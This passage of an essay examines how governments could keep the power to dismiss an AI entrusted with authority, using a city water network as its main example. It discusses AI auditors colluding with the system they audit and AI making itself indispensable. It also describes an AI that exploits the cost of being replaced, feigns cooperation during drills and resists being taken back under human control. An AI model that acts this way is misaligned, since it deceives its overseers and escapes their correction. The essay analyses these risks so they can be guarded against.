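Adding more AI auditors helps less if they share blind spots. If each auditor misses one fault in ten and their mistakes are independent, three auditors will all miss only one fault in a thousand. But if one fault in 20 is of a kind that no AI trained in the usual way can detect, they will all miss at least 50 in a thousand, however many auditors there are. The auditors might also make a deal with the AI they are auditing, as the American and Chinese systems do with each other in AI 2027.

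A government could set a rule that the AI loses its powers whenever its auditors seriously disagree about it. Officials would then only have to notice the disagreement, not work out who was right. But any one auditor could strip the AI of its powers by objecting, and the rule would be useless if nothing could take the AI's place.

### What taking authority back would need

A city that let an AI run its water supply would first need the legal power to take it back. Albania could drop Diella with a new decree, because Diella owns nothing and has no rights. An AI that the law treated as a person would be harder to dismiss, since it might own the pumps and sue the city. Chesterman (2026) argues in *From Slaves to Synths?* that most legal systems could grant AI that status but none has to, and that for now all should refuse. His main worry is that companies would use an AI "person" to escape blame,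 but refusing would also keep AI systems easy to dismiss.

The city would also need people who could still do the work. Suppose 200 engineers can run the network by hand when the AI takes over, and the city needs 100 of them. If it stops hiring and 5 per cent leave each year, it will have too few after 14 years, and the rest will be out of practice. To prevent this, it would have to keep training engineers it didn't appear to need and let them run the network regularly, even though they would do it worse than the AI.

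Those engineers would need a network they could run themselves. An AI that adjusts thousands of valves every second might redesign the pipes so that they work only with its constant adjustments. The warehouse Danaher describes already has this problem. Without the software, someone would have to re-sort the stock before the staff could find anything. The city could require that every change leave the network workable by hand, and accept some leaks and wasted electricity as a result.

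These costs determine how much misconduct the city would tolerate. If going back to human control would cost £2 billion, no council would do it over an error that cost £200 million. An AI that knew the figure could do a good deal of harm without risking being replaced. Paying for a fallback therefore gives the city some influence over the AI, even if it never uses the fallback.

Finally, the AI would have to comply. Rost considers three ways to ensure this and finds problems with all of them. The AI might want to accept correction, but making sure it does is the unsolved problem of alignment. Engineers might build controls that it couldn't get round, but nobody has shown how to do that for such a capable system. Or it might be too weak to resist, in which case it wouldn't be a superintelligence. Rost leaves open a fourth possibility, that a superintelligence might conclude that it governs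 better when people can dismiss it.

The city can test its laws, engineers and old pumps in a yearly drill, but a drill can't settle whether the AI would comply if the city actually tried to take back control. An AI that planned to resist would have every reason to cooperate during drills. It is safest to find out while the AI controls too little for its refusal to matter.

### Central banks and constitutional courts

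Some human institutions are deliberately hard to overrule, but people can still reform them. New Zealand's parliament added employment to its central bank's goals in 2018 and removed it in 2023. Constitutional courts are harder to overrule. The United States Supreme Court struck down a federal income tax in 1895, and the decision stood until a constitutional amendment reversed it in 1913.

An AI with final authority would differ from a court in two ways. Judges retire and die, so even a stubborn court changes in time, while an AI could stay in office for centuries. Judges also depend on others to carry out their rulings, but an AI that controlled infrastructure or the army could enforce its own rulings.

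Making an AI very easy to dismiss would create another danger. Governments that want more power often begin by replacing judges who stand in their way. If a president alone could switch off an AI that guarded against coups, switching it off would be the first step in a coup. Parliaments could require a two-thirds vote instead, but then the AI would keep its powers as long as just over a third of the members supported it, and a very capable AI could probably keep that many happy.

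Rost's requirement that authority lapse unless people renew it would reverse this. If renewal took a two-thirds vote, just over a third of the members could end the AI's authority by refusing. That minority could threaten to withhold renewal to get its way on something else. This risk is easier to bear than an AI nobody can remove, provided the city has kept its engineers and old pumps.
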